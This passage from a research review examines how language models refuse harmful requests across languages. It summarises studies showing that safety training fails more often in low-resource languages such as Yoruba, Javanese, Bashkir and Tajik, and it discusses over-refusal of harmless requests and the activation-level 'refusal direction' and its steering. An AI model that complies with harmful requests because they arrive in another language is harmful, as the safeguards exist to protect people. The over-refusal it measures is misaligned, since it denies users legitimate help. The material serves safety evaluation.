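Suppose Yoruba speakers average 8 on the uncle, Americans average 4, and the model says 6 in Yoruba under every wording. That could be an even mixture of the two, with γ at 0.5, or a value from some third language whose speakers average 6. One question can't decide between these. Over many questions, a researcher can fit

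model's answer = a × Yoruba speakers' average + b × Americans' average + remainder.

A large a and a small b would mean that the model expresses local values, and the reverse would mean that it borrows from American English. If both are small, the remainder is noise if it changes across the repeated wordings. A stable remainder points to borrowing from another language or to some quirk of the text in the low-resource language.

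To detect a true correlation of 0.3 between models and speakers on a single topic, with an 80% chance of success, a study needs about 85 languages. The latest wave of the World Values Survey has questionnaires in a little over 50. Researchers who want an answer about Yoruba will therefore have to use many questions within Yoruba, and they will need funding for the interviews.

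## Refusal of harmful requests in low-resource languages

Developers usually set one refusal policy for all languages, so a researcher can test refusals in Yoruba without interviewing Yoruba speakers. In small-area estimation terms, such a test assumes that A, the variance between communities, is zero. Under that assumption, complete pooling is ideal, and a difference in refusals between languages means that the policy has not carried over properly.

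Early tests found large gaps in safety between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts two of them. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that a leading model's safeguards failed on 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages and on under 1% in English. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found harmful content about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the gap persists. Newer measurements are less consistent. Some find a much smaller gap, and some models now give more harmful answers in English than in any other language tested.

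*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a smaller gap, with no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and 35 to 375 requests in five other languages (9.3%). With only 75 English requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The highest rate, 24% for one set of Yoruba requests, comes from six answers that a small classifier labelled unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker checked them.

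### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request in Javanese for several reasons. It may refuse unreliably in every language, or less reliably in Javanese than in others. The request may be one that most models answer, or one that reads differently in Javanese. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the ten-language refusal test described earlier, built a statistical model to separate these causes. They tested 61 configurations of 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, running each model with up to four settings for how randomly it picks words. With 315 requests, ten languages and ten repeats, they collected 1.9 million answers.

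They used item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the models are the students, and a safe answer counts as a correct one:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + g + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%.

| Symbol | What it measures | Varies with |
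|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | Model |
| δ | How much safer the model is in this language than in English | Model and language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
| g | Difficulty that the language adds to every request | Language |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this request in this language | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

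(Zhang and colleagues write γ for the language term. It has nothing to do with the pooling weight, so g stands for it here.)

Suppose a model has the average θ, about 0.92, and faces a request with β = 0 and the average α, about 2.7. In English, where δ, g and τ are zero by definition, the model answers safely 92% of the time. If the request has a τ of 0.46 in Javanese, which is a typical size, and δ and g are still zero, the rate drops to 78%.

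The data alone can't separate a language's difficulty from the gaps for individual requests in that language, because adding 1 to the difficulty of Javanese and subtracting 1 from the gap for every Javanese request leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 anchor requests, the ones that seemed to behave most alike across languages, and held their gaps close to zero. For the other 275 requests, they used a horseshoe prior, an assumption that most gaps are tiny and a few are large.

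The horseshoe prior shrinks estimates toward zero. In the survey example, every district had the same A, so every estimate from two respondents kept a fifth of its distance from the prediction. The horseshoe gives each gap its own A. In the standard version, √A follows a half-Cauchy distribution, which peaks at zero and has a very long tail. If that distribution has the same scale as the sampling error, the weight A/(A + D) has a 20% chance of being below 0.1, a 20% chance of being above 0.9, and only a 6% chance of being between 0.45 and 0.55. The prior is named for the U shape of this weight's distribution. It shrinks small gaps, which may be noise, to almost nothing, while large gaps with good evidence behind them shrink very little.

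The anchors are the weaker part of the method, because Zhang and colleagues chose them from the same data they wanted to explain. They tested this selection procedure on simulated answers with gaps of realistic sizes. When half the simulated requests had a gap, 27% of the chosen anchors had one. Random selection would have given 50%, so the procedure helps, but it leaves some error in both g and τ.

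### Models that fail most in English

Harmful-compliance rates, averaged over the ten languages, differed a good deal between developers:

| Model family | Lowest configuration | Highest configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT | 4.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemini | 3.5% | 11.8% |
| Grok | 5.3% | 28.1% |

GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, in line with the earlier studies. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. That count is less impressive than it looks because configurations of the same model behave much alike. When Zhang and colleagues used one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models. When they replaced English as the reference point with each of the other nine languages, between 19 and 22 configurations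 were still least safe in English.

One obvious worry is that the models were safe in Javanese only because they failed to understand it. For Grok, Zhang and colleagues had another model look for signs of this, such as a reply in an unrelated language or a request for a translation. They then recalculated the rates without those answers and without requests that the company's servers had blocked:

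| Language | Unsafe answers from Grok | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Incomprehension was most common in Javanese, at about 4%, which is far too rare to explain the difference from English. The check for incomprehension would miss a model that only partly understood a request and refused as a precaution. Still, when the researchers read 300 answers from the configurations that did worst in English, they found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, which doesn't look like confusion.

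This reassurance applies to large commercial models, but *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (October 2026) found a different result for a small one. The study sorted models' answers to harmful requests when they didn't call an outside tool. For Qwen-2.5-3B, only 22% of these answers in Lao and 20% in Haitian Creole were refusals. About three-quarters were misunderstandings or replies that dodged the request because of its language. For the much larger Qwen-3.5-27B, all the sorted answers were refusals.

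The same doubt applies to *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), which finds that small open models usually comply with fewer harmful requests outside English. This could be another case of the English reversal, or a model with a billion parameters may write Irish too badly to help anyone do harm.

### Requests that go wrong in one language

Models can be safe on average in a language and still regularly fail on particular requests. In Javanese, 44% of the 275 non-anchor requests had a gap large enough to make them harder than in English, after allowing for the general effect of the language. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. In all nine languages, most requests were no harder than in English, which fits with English having the highest failure rate overall.

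The language and the type of harm do little to predict which requests have these gaps. Together they explain 8.2% of the variance in τ.

Bad translation seems to account for little of the gaps between languages. Zhang and colleagues found that automatic scores of translation quality explained about 1% of the variance. Those scores can't rule translation out on their own, because they correlate weakly with native speakers' ratings (0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese). But the native speakers' ratings, which are better evidence, were even less related to the gaps.

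Translation quality matters more for the extreme cases. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable problems in 11% of them, although human translators had supposedly produced the set. Poor translations had an average gap of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. In several of the worst cases, the translated request was no longer clearly harmful, so a helpful answer isn't much of a safety failure.

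A single request accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, and raters found that its Bengali and Chinese versions had lost much of the criminal meaning. The request is filed under theft, where it also distorts a broader finding. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft highest at an average of 4.0 among the hundred largest gaps. Without the request's seven biggest gaps, the theft average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination, which they give as an example of an abstract harm with small gaps.

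Native speakers also looked at 30 requests that had large gaps despite perfect translations. They judged that 12 either involved something foreign to speakers of the language, such as an American institution, or sounded less threatening in that language. The assumption that A is zero begins to fail for these 12 requests, because what counts as alarming depends partly on where the speaker lives.

### Predicting a language nobody tested

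Zhang and colleagues also left out each language in turn and predicted its results from the other nine, a synthetic estimate in the survey sense. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen safe answer a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5. The model averaged 0.875 and scored at least 0.765 for every language. When they left out random answers instead of a whole language, it scored 0.939.

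The prompt-specific gaps (τ) don't improve the prediction for a missing language, because there is no data in that language to estimate them. The score is 0.875 with or without them. Each model's general safety and each request's difficulty, both estimated from other languages, are therefore enough to predict fairly well which answers will be unsafe in an untested language.

The comparison with simpler methods is less informative than it looks. Most of the alternatives relied on failure rates from the missing language, so they had no data and scored an AUC of 0.5. Using each model's overall failure rate scored 0.70. Zhang and colleagues didn't try each request's average failure rate in the other languages, which might have come close to the full model. AUC also measures only how well a method ranks answers, while a developer deciding whether to release a model in Javanese needs to know the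 harmful-compliance rate. A method could rank every Javanese answer correctly and still predict a rate of 5% when the true rate is 15%.

Prediction across languages works partly because safety is much like a single trait. Models that refused requests involving one kind of harm generally refused the others. In a factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind many measurements, the main factor was 7.4 times as large as the next. On XSafety, a second collection of requests, the ratio was 3.3, close to the cutoff of 3 that the researchers set for treating safety as one trait.

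### Four West African languages

None of the ten languages comes from West Africa. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. He wrote 14 harmful requests per language and compared them with English counterparts. To express the loss, he defined a measure equal to 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English). Gemini refused about 90% of the English requests, and the other results were:

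| Language | Refusal rate | Loss as published | Loss by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The published losses are differences from 90%, so they understate the loss as Faruna defines it. The small sample is a bigger problem, because 14 requests are too few to establish the order of the four languages, which Faruna reads as evidence that refusals weaken as training data gets scarcer. Five refusals out of 14, roughly the Igala result, are compatible with a true rate from 13% to 65%. Eight out of 14, roughly the Yoruba result, are compatible with a rate from 29% to 82%.

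The drop in the refusal rate from English is too large to be explained by chance, at least in Igala, but other features of the test could have produced much of it. A program counted answers as refusals if they contained English phrases of refusal or had fewer than 20 words. Faruna acknowledges that a model that declined at length in good Yoruba would therefore count as having complied. In addition, the English requests were blunt, while the others were placed in local settings, and he reports that such settings made the model more compliant in English too. The test does document real failures, with one harmful answer in each of the four languages that the model didn't give in English, but it can't show how common they are.

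### Why the results differ

The choice of model explains a good part of the disagreement. A study of GPT models would find that low-resource languages are less safe, while a study of Grok would find that they are safer. But model choice can't explain the difference between Faruna and Zhang and colleagues, who both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Zhang and colleagues' larger study, no Gemini configuration exceeded 11.8% harmful compliance on average across ten languages. Faruna reported that the same model failed to refuse between 45% and 65% of requests in West African languages. Some of the gap may be real, since the studies tested different languages, but they also used different requests and scoring methods.

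Both collections of requests used by Zhang and colleagues were originally in English. A request composed in English, with English slang and American references, may work less well in translation, which would make English look less safe. Zhang and colleagues doubt this explanation because the reversal also appeared on XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. But XSafety is also translated from English, so it can't rule the explanation out. The set of configurations that did worst in English also changed, with eight GPT configurations joining it and eight Grok ones dropping out. Their better argument is that weaker translated requests should affect every model, whereas the reversal on any one collection is confined to certain families.

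Judge models add uncertainty, especially in low-resource languages. Three of them disagreed about whether an answer was safe in 16% of Javanese cases and 9.5% of English ones. Changing the judge from GPT-5.2 to Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the measured failure rate of one configuration of GPT-4o mini from 6.6% to 9.7%, a shift as large as many of the differences between languages. Two of the researchers checked 300 answers by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-5.2. Native speakers helped them with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but they relied on Google Translate for Javanese and Swahili.

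Some designs also bias the comparison with English against other languages. Faruna records a confirmed failure when the model refuses a request in English but answers it in the other language. If a model refused 90% of requests in both languages, and its lapses in one were unrelated to its lapses in the other, 14 requests would still produce an average of 14 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.26 such failures. Just as many would occur in the other direction, but this design doesn't count them. A study that keeps only the requests a model refuses in English has the same flaw, because the English refusal rate is then 100% and no other language can exceed it.

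### What a developer reports

Large AI labs run far bigger tests than most academics can afford and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of these requests when developers accessed it directly, and to 99.53% with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app. A Nigerian company building a Yoruba chatbot with its own instructions would start closer to the lower figure.

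These overall rates pool all seven languages, which can hide a weak one. If each language supplied the same number of requests, 94.67% could mean about 95.7% in six languages and 88.5% in the seventh. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the differences between the same seven languages as minimal, which makes a large hidden gap less likely. But all seven are major languages with a lot of text, so the card's harmful-request results can't show whether the model is safe in Yoruba or Javanese.

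### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would have a harmful-compliance rate of zero. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. They can learn more about what has gone wrong in a language from both rates together than from either alone.

Suppose a model gives each request a score for how harmful it seems and refuses anything above 1.5. In English, harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones 3, and both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. (The numbers are invented.) In another language, three different changes would leave different traces:

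| Situation | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 7% |
| Harmful requests seem milder, averaging 1.5 | 50% | 7% |
| The two kinds are harder to tell apart, averaging 1 and 2 | 69% | 31% |
| The model is more cautious, refusing anything above 0.5 | 99% | 31% |

The evidence on African languages is closest to the second row, though it is thin. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models treat requests for help gaining power, cites a finding of no clear difference between English and African languages in refusals of harmless requests. *TukaBench* (2026) tested models in English and six African languages and found that the models often refused close to half of its harmless requests. It suggests that the models were reacting to alarming words rather than the whole sentence. If so, the problem also affects English speakers.

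*TukaBench* found a clearer difference in deflection, its term for answers that are off the point or incoherent. Deflections were more common in the African languages, even for harmless requests. When the study added deflections to harmful answers, the combined failure rate was higher in the languages with less data. Counting only harmful answers could make a model look safer in Igbo than it is, because deflections would not count as failures.

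Over-refusal in major languages seems to be largely solved in commercial models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 refused none of its harmless test requests when accessed directly and 0.34% in the app. Zhang and colleagues didn't set out to measure over-refusal, but a judge model rated 45 of their 315 supposedly harmful requests as benign or mostly harmless. A model that refused all 45 would have received a perfect safety score on them.

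A model can also harm speakers of low-resource languages when they ask for nothing it should refuse. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Inuwa-Dutse in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. No refusal test would catch this, because the question was harmless and only the answer was wrong.

### When English is the less safe language

If a low-resource language borrows nearly everything from English, its harmful-compliance rate should be close to the English rate, whether that rate is high or low. Grok should therefore have complied with harmful requests in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali nearly as often as in English. It didn't, although the rates followed the order that pooling predicts. Javanese, which has the least text of the three, was closest to English, followed by Swahili and then Bengali. That order would occur by chance one time in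 six.

Depending on the model, low-resource languages can have the highest or the lowest failure rates. Bengali had the lowest rate of all ten languages for Grok, while the GPT models often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese. This conflicts with another implication of pooling, that languages with little data should fall near the middle because a pooled estimate is an average of other languages' values.

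A different kind of shrinkage would fit better. The earlier formula assumed that a language with no post-training data takes over the shared value whole. Perhaps only part of it arrives, and the language stays closer to how the model behaved before post-training. Write c₀ for the harmful-compliance rate before post-training, c for the English rate afterwards, and t for the share of the change that reaches the other language. Its rate is then

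c₀ + t(c − c₀).

Suppose c₀ is 20% and t is one half. If a strict developer lowers the English rate to 3%, the Javanese rate falls to 11.5%, so Javanese is less safe than English. A permissive developer whose training mainly makes the model more willing to help might raise the English rate to 35%. The Javanese rate then rises to only 27.5%, so Javanese is safer. Both patterns occur because only half of the change in English transfers to Javanese. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but they suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently, which is roughly what this account requires.

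Their Grok results allow a crude check. The configurations that reason before answering had a rate of 10.0% in English and 6.8% in Bengali, compared with 35.4% and 18.8% for those that don't. So whatever makes the reasoning configurations safer lowered the rate by 25.4 points in English and 12.0 in Bengali, which gives a t of about 0.47. The drop in Bengali was smaller partly because the rate there had less room to fall. In log-odds, which allow for this, the effect in Bengali was about 70% of the effect in English.

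The numbers also give some reasons to doubt the account. Solving the formula for both pairs of rates gives a c₀ of about 4%, so Grok would have had to be very safe in Bengali before post-training. That is believable only if the untuned model rarely gave a usable answer in Bengali. For the GPT models, which have low rates in English and higher ones in Swahili or Javanese, c₀ would have to be higher. The difference between reasoning and not reasoning may also have little to do with post-training.

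A model's refusals can vary by language. *PowerBench* cites work by Pan and Xu, who found that models from Chinese developers refused more questions about Chinese politics in Chinese than in English. Developers can evidently train refusal behavior specific to a language when they have the data and a motive. Hardly any such data exists for Javanese, so a model's refusal behavior in Javanese has to come from other languages or from pretraining.

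Researchers could separate those two sources by testing an open model in each language before and after post-training. If borrowing is nearly complete, the Javanese refusal rate should end up close to the English rate, wherever it started. If borrowing is partial, the Javanese rate should move in the same direction as the English rate but stop short of it.

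## The refusal signal inside the network

When a model answers a harmful request in Javanese, it may never have learned to refuse in Javanese, or the request may have failed to trigger a refusal mechanism that otherwise works. Researchers can't tell from refusal rates which failure occurred. In open models, they can look for the difference in the activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a request.

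### Computing a refusal direction

Most of this work uses a method that Arditi and colleagues applied to English in 2024. A researcher runs harmful and harmless requests through a model and records the activation at the end of each request, just before the model starts to answer. At any one layer, that activation is a list of several thousand numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. The average of the points for harmful requests gives one centre, and the average for harmless requests gives another. The refusal direction is the arrow from the harmless centre to the harmful one:

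r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Each layer gives a different arrow, and researchers usually keep one that strongly influences refusals, often from a layer near the middle of the network. A request's position along the arrow then serves as a harm score. The name "refusal direction" is slightly misleading, because the arrow depends on the type of request and not on whether the model refused it. A long arrow shows that the network represents the two types differently, but not that the model will refuse the harmful ones.

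To compare another language with English, the researcher computes its arrow in the same way from requests in that language. The two arrows can differ in angle and in length. The cosine measures the angle: it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, combine angle and length in one figure, the retained share:

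retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) = cosine × (length of r_other / length of r_English)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the English arrow was (4, 3) and the other language's was (2, 0). The dot product of the two arrows is 8, and that of the English arrow with itself is 25, so the retained share is 8/25, or 32%. Multiplying the cosine, 0.8, by the ratio of the second arrow's length to the first's, 0.4, also gives 32%. Harmful and harmless requests in the other language are therefore 32% as far apart along the English arrow as they are in English.

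### Why the retained share is not γ

The retained share roughly measures how much a language borrows from English, so it runs in the opposite direction to the pooling weight γ, the share that comes from a language's own data. But subtracting the retained share from one doesn't give γ. A language with a retained share of 5% might have learned to recognise harm in its own way from local text, which would mean a high γ, or it might have learned almost nothing about harm, in which case γ doesn't describe it. Unlike γ, the retained share can also be negative or above 100%. A high share doesn't prove borrowing either, since a developer who trained refusals separately in English and German might end up with two similar arrows.

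The simple pooling theory still predicts a retained share near 100% for a language with no post-training data. A low share would fit better with the partial transfer suggested earlier for Grok.

### One direction in fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that the languages in which a model refuses reliably share a refusal direction. They machine-translated English requests into 13 other languages, including German, Russian, Thai and Yoruba. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different languages were roughly parallel at the layers that mattered for refusal.

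The researchers also strengthened the refusal signal by adding one language's refusal vector to the model's activations while it processed requests in another. With the English vector added, Gemma complied with none of the harmful requests in most languages. The German and Thai vectors worked about as well, so the signal isn't specific to English.

Yoruba was the exception. Without any intervention, Gemma complied with 57% of the harmful Yoruba requests and Llama with 83%. Adding the English refusal direction lowered Gemma's rate only to 28%. Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, so the evidence for a shared direction comes almost entirely from languages with plenty of text. Wang and colleagues say the finding may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

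Before computing each arrow, they dropped the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, which probably makes the arrows look more alike than they are. This is a reasonable way to isolate a refusal signal, but in Yoruba it excludes the requests on which the model fails.

If the arrows are parallel, something else has to explain why models refuse less reliably in some languages. Wang and colleagues point to how cleanly the network separates harmful from harmless requests. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a request's average distance from requests of its own type, a, with its average distance from those of the other type, b:

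silhouette score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Averaged over all requests, the score is near 1 for tight groups that are far apart and near 0 for groups that overlap. English had the highest score in all three models. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German.

A language could also have much the same average refusal direction as English while relying on partly different features. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) broke the activations of three similar models into simpler features and picked out those most closely tied to harmful or safe answers in eight languages, all of which have a fair amount of text available. The extent to which languages shared these features varied with the model and the layer, and the English features were the least similar to the rest.

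### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to three languages with less data, using Qwen2.5-14B. Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, and Tajik, a close relative of Persian, are in Joshi and colleagues' class 1, and Belarusian is in class 3.

| Language | Harmful compliance | Silhouette score | Compliance with the English signal strengthened |
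|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Languages with better separation generally had lower compliance, although Tajik and Bashkir were in the reverse order. Strengthening the English signal almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian and cut it by more than half in Bashkir and Tajik, where a good deal remained.

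These compliance rates count every answer that isn't a refusal, including useless ones. The share of attacks that succeed is a stricter measure, and for Belarusian it is 16%, compared with a compliance rate of 24.7%. The Bashkir and Tajik rates may overstate the danger by more if the model writes those languages badly. Yoruba's lower rate may not reflect greater safety. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

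The arrows followed a similar pattern. The Belarusian arrow was close to the English one, while the Bashkir arrow was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of −0.01. However, Ivanova compared them at layer 30, chosen because it worked for English. The Bashkir arrow was most like the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik arrow at layers 20 to 25. A comparison at a single layer can therefore miss a signal that exists at other layers.

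The most obvious explanation for Belarusian's better results is its similarity to Russian, with which it shares an alphabet and much of its grammar and vocabulary. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.6% of harmful requests in both Russian and English. If the larger model also refuses about as often in Russian as in English, most of its ability to refuse in Russian may carry over to Belarusian. This would fit the earlier evidence that languages borrow from those with similar grammar.

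Tajik also has a large relative, Persian, whose speakers can mostly understand it. But Tajik uses Cyrillic and Persian uses the Arabic script, so the two share few tokens and the model may not connect them. Persian also offers less refusal behavior to borrow than Russian does. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian and 86% in Russian. A shared script isn't enough by itself, since Bashkir also uses Cyrillic and has many Russian loanwords, yet compliance with harmful requests in Bashkir was 88%.

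Belarusian may have more text than the other two languages, and three languages are too few to separate the effect of more text from the influence of Russian. Rewriting the Tajik requests in the Arabic script would be an easy test. If the model then refused about as often as it does in Persian, the Cyrillic script would explain most of its trouble with Tajik.

### Four African languages

Oppong and colleagues compared English with Twi (spoken in Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They started from English questions that a model should decline to answer. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these to produce a literal version, then rewrote them to sound more natural locally. The table gives the retained share at layer 16 for the literal version, followed by the localised one:

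| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Eleven of the 12 pairs of language and model retain under 10% of the English signal, and the exception is Swahili in Llama. Dividing each literal share by its cosine shows that the African-language vectors are between 28% and 60% as long as the English ones, so the shares are low mainly because the vectors point in different directions from the English ones.

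Localising the requests made little difference. It lowered the retained share in ten of the 12 pairs, but never by more than 3.2 percentage points. Local idiom could still matter more than this suggests, because some of the edits were tiny. In a request for help opening a fake bank account, the Swahili speakers changed only the word for "fake", from *bandia* to *feki*. The literal and localised arrows were also nearly parallel, with cosines from 0.95 to 0.996, but some of that similarity comes from subtracting the same average for harmless text to compute both.

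The harmless text is a larger problem. Oppong and colleagues took it from a different source for English than for the African languages, and the Twi examples came from a corpus of translated sentences. An arrow from ordinary Twi sentences to harmful Twi questions partly measures the difference between a sentence and a question. The Twi arrow could therefore point away from the English one even if the model recognises harm in Twi.

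Results from Aziz and colleagues suggest that this did happen. They translated the same harmful and harmless requests into 23 languages and computed one arrow from ten high-resource languages, including English. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher on that arrow than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest results were far better than chance. The languages included Swahili and Amharic, and one of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, at layer 15. For literal requests in Swahili and Amharic, Oppong and colleagues report retained shares below zero in the same model one layer later, which would mean that harmful requests score slightly lower on average than harmless ones. The mismatched harmless text is the most likely reason for this difference, so the figures under 10% probably exaggerate the loss.

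Other measurements with paired requests also give higher shares. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and major Indian languages. The arrows for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had cosines of about 0.9 with the English arrow and were about 60% to 67% as long, which implies retained shares of roughly 53% to 60%. These languages have more text than Twi or Hausa, so the higher shares can't be attributed to the method alone.

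### A missing mechanism or a failed mapping

The model may comply with a harmful Tajik request because it has no mechanism for refusing in Tajik, or because the mapping fails and the request doesn't produce enough of the signal that leads to a refusal. Ivanova's results favour a failed mapping, since strengthening the signal prevented about half of the compliance in both Bashkir and Tajik. If the mechanism were missing, a stronger signal would not make the model refuse.

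A failed mapping would also reconcile her results with those of Wang and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues, since languages can share a mechanism even if requests in low-resource languages often fail to trigger it. Aziz and colleagues found this pattern across three models, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones. Harmful requests in the low-resource languages still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than those in English and similar languages.

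The invented scores used earlier for over-refusal, with harmful English requests averaging 3 and refusals starting above 1.5, show how this works. Suppose harmless requests in another language average 0, as in English, and the average for harmful ones is 3 times the retained share:

| Retained share | Average score of harmful requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 93% |
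| 55% | 1.65 | 56% |
| 27% | 0.81 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 12% |
| 0% | 0 | 7% |

In the same example, with a retained share of 27%, strengthening the signal by adding 1.5 to every score raises refusals of harmful requests from 25% to 79%, but it also raises refusals of harmless requests from 7% to 50%. So if strengthening the signal in Tajik produces more refusals, that shows the model can refuse in Tajik, but not that it recognises which Tajik requests are harmful.

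The mapping can fail at several points, starting with comprehension. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but of only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. A model that can't tell what someone wants has little basis for judging whether the request is harmful. Information about harm may also fade as it passes through the network. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) could detect this information in most of their 18 languages, but in Yoruba and Zulu detection was close to chance in the late layers.

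The network may detect that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 subnetworks, called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts at each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language in the middle of the network, but at most two at the last layer. The model detects harm in much the same way across these languages, but the later steps that produce a refusal seem to differ more.

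Aziz and colleagues provide the best evidence that a failed mapping isn't the whole problem. They trained a classifier to spot harmful requests from the model's activations, and strengthened the refusal signal only for the requests it flagged. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that the model still answered. In Qwen, it had flagged 68% of such requests, so the model answered those despite the stronger signal. Part of the mechanism may be missing for those requests, or the added signal may have been too weak.

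A failed mapping would also explain why borrowing is only partial. A model seems to apply its English refusals in Yoruba only to the extent that it represents Yoruba requests the way it represents English ones. Consistent with this, *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that languages sharing more of a model's safety pathways with English were safer to begin with. If borrowing depends on shared representations, the languages with the least text of their own would also be the least able to borrow.

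### Geometry and behaviour

These measurements don't always predict what a model will do. In Llama, harmful and harmless requests were better separated in Yoruba than in German, with silhouette scores of 0.32 and 0.22, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Oppong and colleagues also calculated how likely their models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal phrase. Hausa, whose retained shares are all close to zero, had the highest average probability for literal requests, at 3.6%. Swahili's was 0.2%, despite its high retained share in Llama. Some of this mismatch may arise because a list of standard phrases misses refusals that are worded differently.

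Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals in Gemma 2 9B. They fell into two groups, one for safety and content rules and the other for requests that don't make sense as tasks. A retained share measured on harmful requests therefore covers only some of the reasons a model might refuse.

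Most of these models date from 2024 and have no more than 14 billion parameters. Comprehension improves considerably with size. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, larger and closed models correctly identified 60.1% to 94.7% of goals in the four lower-resource languages. The mapping may therefore fail less often in current commercial models, most of which had far lower failure rates in Javanese and Swahili than these small models had in Yoruba or Tajik. Outside researchers can't check this, because computing a refusal direction requires access to a model's activations.

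## Unstable answers and thin measurements

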